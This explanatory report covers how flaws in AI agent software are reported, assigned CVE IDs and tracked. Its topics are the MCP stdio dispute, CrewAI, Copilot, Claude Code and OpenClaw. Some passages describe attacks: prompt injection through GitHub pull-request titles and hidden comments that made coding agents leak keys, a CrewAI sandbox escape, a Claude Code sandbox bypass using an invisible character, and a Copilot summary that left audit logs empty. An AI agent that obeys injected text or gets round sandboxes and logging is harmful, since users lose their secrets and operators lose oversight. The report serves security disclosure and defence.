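The researchers repeatedly asked Anthropic, which created MCP, to change the design. According to OX Security, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was intended, that the way stdio starts programs was a secure default, and that developers were responsible for checking what they passed to it and removing anything dangerous. Anthropic declined to change the protocol and did not object to publication.

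Anthropic had already donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, as Tom's Hardware noted in its report on the dispute, but the MCP project takes much the same position in its own documents. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains that once someone starts a malicious local server, it can already run any code. The kits therefore don't try to protect the agent and a local server from each other, and anyone who wants to isolate a server has to arrange that separately.

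Several other vendors also rejected reports. Those named in the advisory include LangChain, FastMCP, Amazon's AWS Labs and NVIDIA, which publish connecting software, and OpenHands and Promptfoo, which publish applications. OX Security summarises their reasons as follows.

- The product exists to let users run code. This is a good answer if the only people who can use it are entitled to run code on that machine. It doesn't help a platform that anyone can register for.
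- The software only passes commands along, so the developers who build on it are responsible for using it safely. This is Anthropic's argument again.
- The code runs in a sandbox, where it cannot reach other users' data. The researchers accept this, but point out that an attacker could still use the vendor's computers to mine cryptocurrency or to relay traffic.

Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* reports a further defence from the security company ARMO. ARMO argued that stdio is no more dangerous than the everyday commands programmers use to download and install other people's code, and that teams should be as careful with MCP servers as with any other package. The comparison works well for a developer's laptop but badly for a web platform, because no sensible operator lets anonymous visitors install packages on its server. Patch Day Alert replies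 that the designer of a default bears some responsibility when so many developers make the same mistake with it.

The researchers wanted the problem fixed once, at the source, and flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists their four proposals. The kits could start a server only if it is described in a manifest, a file that would replace free-form commands. They could block high-risk programs by default. They could require developers to turn on a clearly labelled dangerous mode before a command could include variable parts. Registries could require each server to have a security manifest signed by a developer with a verified identity.

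Vendors and self-hosting adopters would still have to upgrade after a change to the kits, so OX Security overstates the case when it says the change would instantly protect every product built on them. Its researchers also got past the lists of permitted programs in both Upsonic and Flowise, which is evidence against relying on such lists. The dangerous mode looks more promising. A careless developer could still switch it on, but the decision would be visible in the code, where a colleague or an automated check could flag it.

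### What the CVE rules imply

Under rule 4.2.14, the dispute depends on whether there is a secure way to use the kits' ability to start local programs. If there is, each vulnerable product needs its own ID; otherwise, they all share one. The CVE Program records no change to this rule in its August 2026 revision, so the same test applied in April.

The evidence mostly supports Anthropic on this question. OX Security itself advises developers to keep users' input away from the function that starts programs, or to let users choose only from preconfigured, trusted commands. A product that does either uses the kit securely. The developers of LiteLLM, a gateway through which organisations send requests to many models, fixed the problem in its own code. Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) explain in *Security Update* that an attacker had always needed a valid LiteLLM key, and that the patched version also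 requires an administrator's role. The kit could hardly have made that change for them, because it has no information about which LiteLLM users are administrators.

The rule depends on whether a secure option exists, not on how easy it is to find. The researchers could answer that a secure option hardly counts if competent developers keep missing it, and that two teams who saw the danger still failed to prevent it. This is a good argument for redesigning the kits, but it does not change the rule. A CNA that is only half persuaded should still assign separate IDs, because that is the advice for uncertain cases. A single ID would require a clear finding that nobody can use the feature safely.

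The researchers have a better argument under the rule on insecure defaults. If running any command without a check is an insecure default, then the kits themselves are vulnerable, and under rule 4.2.13 each kit would share one ID with all the products that include it. The Python kit provides a partial precedent. Before version 1.23.0, its protection against DNS rebinding, a technique that lets a malicious website send requests to a program on the visitor's own machine, was off by default. ReleaseAlert's *CVE History* lists this as a vulnerability in the kit, even though developers could have turned the protection on themselves and MCP's guidance already advised against running such servers without a login.

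The two defaults differ in what a developer has to do before an attacker can get in. A developer who ran a local web-based server without a login and kept the default settings was exposed to DNS rebinding. With stdio, the kit runs only the command the product passes to it, so an attacker gets in only if the product's developers have let outsiders influence that command. The rules therefore favour separate IDs for the products. They do not settle whether the MCP project should make the mistake harder to make, and a vendor can reasonably improve a design that has no CVE ID.

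In practice, CNAs have assigned the IDs product by product, but the labels are confusing. MITRE's *CVE-2026-30623* describes a flaw in LiteLLM, which ran the commands it received without validating them. The title of LiteLLM's own notice attributes the flaw to "Anthropic's MCP SDK". *MCP Security*, from the documentation of the small agent framework llmist, presents the ID as covering four official SDKs. An adopter who believed this might wait for a new SDK when the fix was a new version of LiteLLM. The CVE record does little to prevent this mistake, because its vendor and product fields contain only "n/a" and LiteLLM's name appears in the description.

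Even the number of flaws in LiteLLM is open to argument. AhnLab's *LiteLLM Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-42271)* covers a second ID, for the functions that test an MCP server before a user adds it. LiteLLM's notice describes these functions and the one for adding servers as parts of a single problem, with a single fix. Two IDs are still correct if each function needed its own permission check, because the developers could then have repaired one and left the other vulnerable. If both relied on the same faulty code, there should be only one ID. Either way, an adopter who judges products by their number of CVE IDs would count this single fix twice.

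Separate IDs also leave gaps. A scanner that finds an MCP kit inside an agent has no basis for a warning about stdio, because the kit has no ID for that issue. The advisory lists LangFlow, a visual tool for building agents, without an ID, and gives none for the reports that vendors rejected.

### Changes since April

The MCP project released a new specification on 28 July 2026, the first since the dispute became public. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists extensive revisions, including the removal of sessions and stricter handling of logins. None of the listed changes requires a manifest, restricts which programs can run or otherwise limits local commands. Stdio remains part of the protocol. The project also adopted a policy of waiting at least twelve months between marking a feature as outdated and removing it, so retiring free-form commands would take at least a year.

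The project has relied on guidance instead. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, updated for the July specification, maintains that stdio "itself is not inherently vulnerable". But it warns about setups where a separate service starts local servers on a client's behalf, because an attacker who takes over the client's web page could run programs on the machine. It says products that let users add a local server with one click must show the complete command, identify it as potentially dangerous and wait for explicit approval. It only recommends running the server in a sandbox.

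These requirements address the coding assistants' problem fairly well, since a user who sees the whole command has a chance of noticing something odd. They do much less for a shared platform, where the person who enters and approves the command may be the attacker and the machine belongs to somebody else. The platform's vendor has to decide who may add a local server, as LiteLLM's vendor did.

The project may still change the kits. Model Context Protocol's Security Interest Group, which is open to anyone, covers the isolation of local servers, how a product can verify the programs it starts, and common security defaults across the kits. The group examines proposals and passes them to the teams responsible for the specification and the kits, and those teams would have to make any change.

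## From private report to public advisory

The invented ExampleDesk flaw went smoothly from private report to upgrade. But with real agents, a vendor may be unable to reproduce the attack, fix the flaw without telling anybody, or have hundreds of other reports to read first.

### Reporting an attack that only sometimes works

A report usually reaches the vendor through a security email address, a private web form or a bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for valid findings. The vendor's staff check that the report concerns their product and that nobody has already reported the same vulnerability. They then try to reproduce the attack.

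Because a model's output varies, a vendor may need many attempts to reproduce an attack. If an attack works one time in five, a vendor who tries it five times has about a one in three chance of seeing only failures, and would need 14 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. A useful report therefore includes the number of times the researcher tried the attack, how often it worked, the exact model version, the settings, the enabled tools and the full injected text. A saved transcript of a whole run, including the tool calls, is even better.

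The transcript lets an engineer test the software without the model. In one of the Semantic Kernel flaws, the model passed code to a search tool that expected a city name. An engineer could copy that call from a transcript and send it straight to the framework. If the code runs, the flaw is real, however rarely the model makes such a call, and the engineer can repeat the call later to test the fix. A fix that only makes the model less likely to follow injected text is much harder to confirm, because an attack that still works one time in ten has about a 4% chance of failing 30 times in a row.

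Researchers who test hosted products also cannot keep the old version. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes a July 2025 report to Microsoft about its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft marked the report as "reproducing" on 7 July. When the researcher went back three days later to collect more evidence, Copilot already behaved differently, and he worried that Microsoft would say it could not reproduce the problem. Microsoft did not say that, but GitHub, which it owns, did in another case. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that GitHub dismissed an attack on its Copilot coding agent as a known issue that it could not reproduce, and later paid the finder $500. Researchers who test hosted agents should save dated transcripts before they report a problem.

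### Embargoes and deadlines

Once the vendor accepts the report, both sides normally keep it secret until a fix is ready, a period called the embargo. The CVE Program does not set the embargo's length and leaves disclosure policy to each CNA. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, gives 90 days as the common limit. It also samples 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that allows vendors 120 days. The median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

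An embargo protects users only if nobody else finds the flaw before it ends. That used to be a fairly safe assumption, but it now looks weaker. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of secretly held flaws each year. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer who found that his AI agents could work out an exploit from a rough idea of the flaw, before a public patch existed. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) identifies him as Anil Madhavapeddy and reports his argument that open-source projects need to patch and release faster. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the web programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended. Linux maintainers now ask finders to treat any bug found with a language model as already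 public.

These cases have not yet changed the overall figures. For flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay between record and listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues. The listings miss attacks that nobody noticed, but they give little reason to abandon embargoes. Vendors still need a plan for publishing early if details of an embargoed flaw leak.

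The CVE rules set deadlines mainly for flaws that are already public. The CNA with the first chance to assign an ID is often the vendor, and the next step depends on its answer. A "Root" is an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs.

| Situation | Next step under the rules |
|---|---|
| The flaw is still private, and the CNA decides it is not a vulnerability | The person who asked for an ID must use the dispute process |
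| The flaw is still private, and the CNA accepts it but will not assign an ID | The person who asked may go to a CNA of last resort, or assign the ID if they are a suitable CNA themselves |
| The flaw is public, and the CNA refuses or does not answer within 72 hours | The Root must decide whether it is a vulnerability and, if so, have another CNA assign an ID within 72 hours of learning of the refusal |
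| The CNA has made an ID public | The CNA must publish the record within 72 hours |
| Someone else has made the ID public | The CNA should publish the record within 72 hours of finding out |

If everyone follows these rules, an uncooperative vendor can delay the CVE ID for a public flaw by about six days. No rule limits how long a private report can wait. CNAs have also been slow to take responsibility for public flaws, each expecting another to act. In November 2025, the CVE Program's board heard about an experiment called "Dibs", in which CNAs use a GitHub channel to agree on who will handle an urgent case. By then, CNAs had settled more than ten cases this way.

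### CrewAI and the work of a coordinator

A finder can also bring in a coordinator, an organisation that contacts the vendor, tracks its responses and publishes its own notice. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which CISA sponsors, did this after Yarden Porat of the security company Cyata found four flaws in CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents.

The CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) describes four vulnerabilities that an attacker could combine if they could inject text into an agent that had CrewAI's code tool. This tool ran Python code inside Docker, which keeps a program separate from the rest of the machine. If Docker was unavailable, the tool switched to a weaker sandbox, and code could escape because the sandbox didn't block a module that can call low-level system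 functions (CVE-2026-2275). CrewAI also failed to check properly that Docker was still running (CVE-2026-2287). Another tool read any file on the server whose path it received (CVE-2026-2285), and the search tools fetched any web address, including those of internal services (CVE-2026-2286).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 January | The coordinator notifies CrewAI |
| 26 March | The flaws become public |
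| 30 March | The coordinator publishes its note, with no complete patch available |
| 20 May | CrewAI states that it has fixed all four flaws, and the coordinator revises the note |

CrewAI had responded to only two of the four flaws when the note was published, 84 days after the notification. It pointed out that its documentation described the switch to the weaker sandbox, but accepted that users might expect Docker's protection throughout. It planned to block the missing module and was considering an option to stop running code whenever Docker was unavailable.

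The note revealed the flaws to attackers before a patch was available, but it also advised adopters to disable the code tool where possible, keep untrusted text away from the agent and monitor Docker. CrewAI eventually went further than it had planned in March. It removed the code tool, told developers to use external sandboxes, and added shared checks on file paths and web addresses to more than 20 other tools.

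The note is still easy to misread. Its "Solution" paragraph keeps the March wording that no complete patch exists. CrewAI's statement that "current releases" contain all the fixes appears further down the page, without a version number. Rapid7, a security company, lists a later flaw in CrewAI before version 1.15.1, in a function with the same name as the address check added in the repair. The function looked up an address once, approved it and passed on the original link, so an attacker could offer a link that seemed harmless during the check and then led to an internal service.

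### Fixes that vendors did not announce

CrewAI's users had to install the fix themselves, so somebody had to tell them about it. A vendor that hosts the agent can fix a flaw for all its users without announcing it.

Microsoft did this with the Copilot flaw from July 2025. When Copilot reads a file for a user, it should record the access in the customer's audit log, which companies use to investigate leaks and meet legal duties. If the user asked for a summary that didn't link to the file, the log entry was empty. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential files this way without the log recording the access. Zack Korman found the flaw by accident, so ordinary users had probably caused gaps in their employers' logs too. He later learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had reported it a year earlier.

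Microsoft scheduled the full fix for 17 August and allowed Korman to publish from the next day. It would not assign a CVE ID. According to Pistachio, Microsoft first said it gives IDs to fixes when customers have to act to stay protected, then said it had rated this flaw "important", not "critical". It also told Korman it did not plan to notify customers. heise online's *AI assistant* likewise reported that Microsoft had informed neither the people affected nor the public.

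A later Copilot flaw suggests that severity was the deciding factor. SearchLeak, discovered by the security company Varonis, let an attacker steal emails and login codes through a specially made link. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) lists it as CVE-2026-42824. Windows Report's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot SearchLeak Vulnerability That Could Expose Emails and Files* explains that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and customers didn't need to do anything. So Microsoft does assign IDs to hosted flaws that need no customer action, at least when it considers them critical.

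Other vendors have been quiet about software that customers have to update. The researcher Aonan Guan attacked three agents that work on code stored on GitHub: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. He put instructions in places where outsiders can write, such as the title of a proposed change or a hidden comment, and the agents leaked keys and access tokens. Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10, paid $100 and added a warning to its documentation. Google paid an undisclosed sum. The Next Web found that none of the three companies had published an advisory or assigned a CVE ID, although some users had locked their set-up to an older, vulnerable version.

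Guan had a similar complaint about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs on the user's machine. Its sandbox was supposed to let the agent contact only approved websites. An attacker could bypass it by adding an invisible character and then an approved name to the end of a forbidden address. The filter matched the approved ending, but the operating system stopped reading at the invisible character and connected to the forbidden site. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, Anthropic replied that its own team had found the problem first. It had put the fix in a public code repository on 27 March 2026 and released it on 31 March, three days before Guan's report. That explains why Guan's report was a duplicate, but not why Anthropic didn't notify users. Those who relied on the release notes or a scanner could not have learned about the flaw, even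 though the fix was visible in the repository.

Anthropic has fixed some reported flaws in Claude Code. Praetorian, a security company, reported that Claude Code trusted any web address that began with an approved name. Anthropic acknowledged the report within a day, fixed the flaw and assigned CVE-2026-24052. Microsoft also found that Claude Code could read a system file containing an automated job's Anthropic key, and published its account after Anthropic had blocked access in version 2.1.128.

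### When a hosted fix deserves a notice

The best argument for not publishing an advisory is that advisories should help their readers do something. Security teams already receive more of them than they can study, and a vendor may change a hosted agent every day. If each small improvement to an injection filter produced an advisory, customers would soon stop reading them. Publishing the text of an attack could also help someone use it against a rival product with the same weakness.

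Customers might need to do more than install a fix, however. The CVE rules recommend disclosure and an ID when a flaw could cause significant harm, or when it requires "action or risk assessment" by anyone other than the vendor or the CNA. Korman relied on the second condition. A hospital that used Copilot's log to show who had opened patients' files could not repair the old entries, but it needed to know that some might be missing. A flaw that may have exposed messages or keys also gives customers a reason to search their records and replace credentials. The rule against deciding solely by type of technology applies to cloud services too.

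The worry that disclosure will help attackers is more reasonable before the flaw is repaired than after. A vendor can state what the flaw exposed and between which dates without publishing the attack method. It can also write directly to affected customers, which would have met the most urgent need in the Copilot case. But a private message doesn't help an adopter still choosing between platforms, who will see a clean public record for the vendor that kept quiet and a list of flaws for the one that disclosed them.

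A vendor can reasonably stay silent about improving a filter if there is no sign that the old one let anything through. Silence is hard to justify when customers' data may have leaked or their logs may be wrong, and almost impossible to justify when customers install the software themselves.

### More reports than people can check

Vendors now make these decisions under much more pressure. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Only 2,290 of the new records list an AI system as the finder, but most records list no tool, so the true number is probably much higher. The number of records that vendors issued for their own software grew faster than the number from outside researchers.

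Incorrect reports also waste time. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* describes how submissions to Bugcrowd, a bounty platform whose clients include OpenAI, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026. Most were false or of low quality. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already suspended their paid bounties in January, and the software company Nextcloud paused its programme in April.

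The CVE Program held its forum on the subject on 30 July. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered, and hundreds answered questions during the event. Some were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before, and many said checking them had become the main bottleneck. Poor reports used to be easy to spot, but now they are often well written and still wrong. Participants also described backlogs and burnout.

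AI had helped some of them reproduce flaws, draft records and write fixes. Researchers tended to be positive about automation, while open-source maintainers mostly said it had saved them little work. One speaker, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security, objected to the alarm. He argued that the catalogue is growing partly because more organisations are reporting flaws, and that only a small share of those flaws need urgent action.

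The poll is weak evidence of how common these problems are. People chose to attend, and those with the longest queues had the most reason to. Nearly half of the participants worked on receiving and checking reports. The CVE Program says the organisers treated the poll as a trial for a broader survey. However, the growth in published records and the suspended bounties do support the poll's overall findings.

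Speakers mostly wanted finders to do more before submitting a report. A good report would be short and include a working demonstration, a test and, if possible, a patch. A team at the University of California, Irvine, is developing a tool called MINT that checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist. It also compares the claimed severity with the project's security policy and leaves the decision to a person.

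### The AI laboratories as finders

AI companies now send many of these reports themselves. Lbath and colleagues compared how often the recipients fixed the flaws.

| Source of the reports | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Big Sleep agent | 87 | 82 (94%) |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | 1,871 | 464 (25%) |
| OpenAI's Patch the Planet initiative | 2,118 | 506 (24%) |
| Anthropic, sent directly to maintainers | 3,216 | 165 (5%) |

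The programmes chose different software and sent their reports at different times, so the table does not show that one company's reports are better than another's. Some recipients may still be working on recent reports. Even so, AI companies and maintainers both knew about thousands of flaws while users were still waiting for fixes.

OpenAI has proposed a five-stage procedure, based on its work on PHP, for handling critical flaws in widely used software (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*).

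1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and build a fix, and AI models look for ways round it.
2. A few organisations that need time to prepare, such as hosting companies, receive early notice.
3. Governments join.
4. The maintainers inform a wider circle of distributors and operators.
5. After the patch is out, everyone involved publishes guidance and helps with installation.

The maintainers decide who learns what, and each organisation receives only the details it needs. The participants would reconsider the timetable if the flaw leaked or attackers began exploiting it. Early notice could help many agent platforms that share one vulnerable library, but it also means more people might leak the flaw. Zorz notes that OpenAI has asked for advice on how to balance this benefit against the risk.

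The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* offers leading AI companies an initial six-month role as CNAs for flaws they discover. Participating companies must meet certain conditions. After the six months, the CVE Program will review the results and may continue, change or end the arrangement.

- People must validate the findings, and each one needs evidence that others can reproduce.
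- The company may not assign an ID if the product's vendor is itself a CNA. If the vendor's policy names another CNA, the company must normally work with that one.
- If the vendor has no CNA, the company must let it choose one. After 72 hours without an ID from anyone else, the company can assign the ID and publish the record.
- The company must notify the vendor before publishing, and offer a fix or workaround where feasible.
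- It must not assign an ID for an attack that would work only in an unsupported or unrealistic installation.

The 72-hour limit would prevent long arguments over who should assign an ID, but it gives volunteers who maintain a small agent framework very little time to understand the report, write a fix and test it. Under the other conditions, companies should avoid exposing users before a fix exists, so a careful company would wait longer, but the pilot sets no minimum embargo.

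Under the pilot, every publicly disclosed flaw that meets the CVE criteria should also get an ID and a record, whatever its severity. Several of the same companies have been less strict about flaws in their own agents. Microsoft told Korman that a flaw in a hosted service gets an ID only if it is rated critical. Anthropic assigned an ID in Praetorian's case but none for Guan's two findings, although it had rated one of them critical. Google and GitHub paid for Guan's reports without issuing IDs. OpenAI's five-stage plan covers other people's software and includes no commitments about OpenAI's own agents. A bounty programme is therefore good evidence that a company accepts reports, but not that customers will hear about them.

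### Reporting duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has made some of this reporting compulsory. Its Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, applies to software and connected devices that companies supply commercially in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report two kinds of event to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single online platform. The Act as adopted in 2024 sets these deadlines.

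| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident affecting the product's security |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | One month after the fuller notification |

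The manufacturer must also inform affected users and tell them, where necessary, how to protect themselves. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration does not meet this definition, so neither Korman's report nor Guan's would have triggered these duties by itself. The Act covers a vendor's remote services only where a product needs them to perform one of its functions, so an agent that exists purely as a website may fall outside it.

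Volunteers who publish an agent framework without any commercial activity have no duties under the Act. A company that sells a platform built on their framework is a manufacturer and must report an exploited vulnerability in its product, even if the faulty code came from the volunteers. The Act also covers "open-source software stewards", such as foundations that give lasting support to software intended for commercial use. They must report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that they take part in development, but are exempt from the Act's fines.

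Most of the Act's other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers of products that the Act covers will then need a policy on coordinated disclosure. Once a security update is available, they will also have to publish a description of the flaw, its severity and its effects. In justified cases, they may delay publication until users have had a chance to install the update.

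## Where flaws are recorded and how to follow them

A published flaw soon has entries in several databases, with different identifiers and sometimes different facts. Adopters who follow only one database will miss some flaws, but if they follow them all, they will count some flaws several times. Both problems appear in the records of OpenClaw, a self-hosted, open-source agent platform. *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (Gooding, 2026) reports that OpenClaw became the most-starred project on GitHub within weeks of its launch. Within three weeks of going viral, it had more than 200 published security advisories.

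### What each record adds

| Record | Who produces it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's advisory | The vendor | The fix, any workaround and the conditions an attack needs |
| GHSA in GitHub's database | The maintainers or GitHub | A package name and version range that scanners can read |
| CVE record | A CNA | An ID that nearly all security tools recognise |
| NVD entry | NIST, starting from the CVE record | For some flaws, a score, a weakness type and a standard product name |
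| OSV entry | Various package databases | The same layout for many kinds of package |
| European databases | ENISA, CIRCL and national agencies | Copies of CVE records, often with other data beside them |
| KEV catalog | CISA | Confirmation that attackers have used the flaw |

Maintainers first publish a GHSA on their project's own security page, and it may take a while to appear in GitHub's central database. Gooding cites a 2026 study, led by researchers at Fluminense Federal University, of more than 288,000 advisories in the database. GitHub had reviewed only about 8% of them, and Dependabot sends no alerts for the rest. The unreviewed share is probably smaller for agent packages, because the database also contains CVE records for firmware, desktop programs and other software that Dependabot doesn't cover.

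OSV is both a format for open-source vulnerabilities and a database of entries in that format. For example, OSV's *GHSA-47q7-97xp-m272* (2026) lists the package "openclaw" and marks every version before 2026.2.13 as affected. An "aliases" field holds the flaw's other identifiers. In OSV's *CVE-2026-28464* (2026), that field contains a GHSA ID, so a program can match the CVE and GHSA entries for the same flaw.

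ENISA's European Union Vulnerability Database is based on CVE IDs, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* points out, so it is unlikely to fill many gaps in the CVE catalogue. GCVE is more useful for checking a record, because it shows the CNA's data, NIST's additions and CISA's assessment on one page. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, publishes notices that each cover several flaws in a product. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, republishes them.

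The KEV catalog is much shorter than the others and more urgent. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) reports that CISA added four flaws on 20 November 2026 and gave US federal agencies until 23 November to deal with them. Radical Notion's *npm openclaw Vulnerabilities* counted 401 CVE records for OpenClaw, including 11 with a publicly available exploit. None were in the KEV catalog, so an adopter who followed only that catalog would have missed them.

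### How a scanner matches a record to installed software

A scanner needs a name and a version that appear both in the vulnerability record and on the adopter's machine. For software from a package registry, a public site where developers download code, the best name is a package URL (PURL). For example, `pkg:npm/openclaw@2026.2.12` means version 2026.2.12 of the package "openclaw" from npm, the main registry for JavaScript.

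1. The scanner reads the files in which the package manager lists what it has installed, and builds a PURL for each package.
2. It searches a database for records with the same registry and package name.
3. It compares the installed version with the affected range and raises an alert if the version falls inside it.

The NVD uses a different scheme, Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), which names a vendor and a product. OpenClaw's CPE is `cpe:2.3:a:openclaw:openclaw:*:*:*:*:*:node.js:*:*`. The "a" stands for application, the next two fields give the vendor and product, and "node.js" is the environment OpenClaw runs in. Each asterisk means "any". The version field is an asterisk here because the record gives the affected range separately.

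A CPE can describe software that is in no registry, such as an operating system or a firewall. But somebody has to choose the vendor and product names, and the scanner has to match installed programs to them. A PURL avoids this guesswork because the registry has already fixed the package's name. At the CVE Program's July 2026 forum, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers cause false alarms and manual checking. She suggested putting PURLs in software bills of materials (SBOMs), which are machine-readable lists of a product's components and versions.

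A vulnerability scanner can correctly match an installed version to a recorded flaw that is irrelevant to the adopter. CVE-2026-26323 is a command injection flaw with a severity score of 8.6, and its record lists OpenClaw versions 2026.1.8 to 2026.2.13 as affected. According to the *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* (2026), the flaw is in a script that only the project's own contributors run, and the ordinary installation doesn't include it. A scanner that compares names and versions will still alert every adopter with one of those versions. It will also miss flaws in a library whose code a vendor has copied into its own product, because the package manager's files then have no entry for that library.

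### A timing flaw with two CVE IDs

Two OpenClaw records from March 2026 show how these databases work together and how a mistake spreads between them. Both describe a flaw in OpenClaw's hooks, which let other programs send requests to the agent if they supply a secret token. OpenClaw checked the token with an ordinary text comparison, which typically stops at the first wrong character. A guess that begins correctly therefore takes very slightly longer to reject, and an attacker who times many guesses could work out the token piece by piece. The fix is a comparison that always takes the same time. According to the maintainers' advisory, the attack would usually need hooks exposed to an untrusted network and a great many requests, and ordinary network delays make the timing hard to measure.

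GitHub issued a GHSA ID for each advisory. The CVE IDs came from VulnCheck, a security company that is a CNA but has no part in developing OpenClaw. The dates below come from GCVE's *CVE-2026-28464* (2026) and *CVE-2026-28475* (2026), and from its copies of the two advisories.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 February | The flaw becomes public |
| 27 February | VulnCheck reserves both CVE IDs, 78 seconds apart |
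| 2 March | GitHub reviews both advisories and publishes them in its database |
| 5 March | VulnCheck publishes both CVE records, and the NVD copies them 17 minutes later |
| 9 March | CISA adds its assessment, which lists no known exploitation |

NIST's analysts also added their own severity scores. A scanner that relies on CVE IDs could not have found the flaw until 18 days after it became public, while one that uses GitHub's reviewed advisories could have found it three days earlier.

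The two sets of records agree on some points and differ on others.

| | CVE-2026-28464 | CVE-2026-28475 |
|---|---|---|
| GHSA ID | GHSA-jmm5-fvh5-gf4p | GHSA-47q7-97xp-m272 |
| Flaw named in the GHSA's title | Token comparison | Secrets written to disk |
| Flaw described in the GHSA's text | Token comparison | Token comparison, in identical words |
| Code change that fixed it | 113ebfd | 113ebfd |
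| First safe version in the CVE record | 2026.2.12 | 2026.2.13 |
| Finder credited in the CVE record | @akhmittra | Francois Paul Lambert |
| VulnCheck's score (CVSS 3.1) | 5.9, Medium | 4.8, Medium |
| NIST's score (CVSS 3.1) | 7.5, High | 3.7, Low |

GCVE's *GHSA-47Q7-97XP-M272* (2026) and *GHSA-JMM5-FVH5-GF4P* (2026) almost certainly describe the same timing flaw. Both cite the same code change as the fix, and their text matches, including the thanks to the finder, @akhmittra.

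The odd title and the second finder have two likely explanations. Lambert may have reported the timing flaw independently, in which case the maintainers published it twice and gave one advisory the wrong title. Or he may have reported the problem named in the title, and somebody pasted in the wrong description. VulnCheck's CVE record would then credit him with a flaw he didn't report, and the problem he did report would have no accurate record under either ID.

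The second possibility matters more to adopters. CVE Reports' *GHSA-47Q7-97XP-M272* (2026) describes a flaw that fits the title. OpenClaw's configuration file can contain placeholders instead of actual keys, and some maintenance commands replaced those placeholders with the keys. An affected adopter would have to search the file for exposed keys and replace them, but would not know to do so after reading about a timing attack. However, CVE Reports gives 2026.2.7 as the first safe version, which matches neither CVE record, so its account justifies little more than checking the file.

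The CVE Program can reject a duplicate record, which means users should ignore its ID. GCVE's copies from autumn 2026 still listed both records as published. While both remain published, an adopter with version 2026.2.12 would get an alert for CVE-2026-28475 but not for CVE-2026-28464, although the maintainers' text lists that version as safe. An organisation that sets deadlines by NIST's scores would have two deadlines for the same upgrade.

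Other databases copied the problem. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28475* (2026) repeats the title about secrets above the text about timing. GitLab also lists the other advisory twice, under its GHSA ID and its CVE ID, so its database contains three entries for one faulty comparison.

### Old names, withdrawn duplicates and late IDs

A search for OpenClaw's current package name alone could miss early vulnerability records, because the project was first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. CVE-2026-24763 lists "clawdbot" as both vendor and product. CVE-2026-25253 lists OpenClaw as the product, but its package URL (PURL) still points to the old npm package. Jerry Gamblin's *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* follows records under all three names.

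The reverse problem, in which a scanner misses flaws, may be worse. An adopter who installed Clawdbot and never upgraded has a very old version, but records that name only the "openclaw" package will not match it. The scanner may therefore report fewer flaws for that machine than for one with a newer version.

GitHub withdraws some duplicate advisories, which makes them harmless unless a scanner ignores withdrawals and reports the same flaw twice. Corgea's *Duplicate Advisory* shows one of these, which describes how OpenClaw restored its configuration file with permissions that let other users of the machine read it. GitHub's database now directs readers to the original advisory, GHSA-rwp6-7w3q-75fq (CVE-2026-53856). The duplicate reads like a CVE description, so the database probably created it when the CVE record arrived. Corgea lists several more OpenClaw duplicates of this kind.

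Many OpenClaw advisories initially had no CVE ID. In late February 2026, VulnCheck found 170 without one and tried to claim them all through the CNAs' "Dibs" channel. It had already contacted two maintainers, one of whom did not respond, while the other replied that "GHSA's are fine at this stage, thanks." MITRE objected that Dibs was for individual vulnerabilities that met certain criteria and that a CNA could not use it to claim everything from one vendor. VulnCheck accepted that a mass request was the wrong format but went on to publish dozens of OpenClaw records on 5 March.

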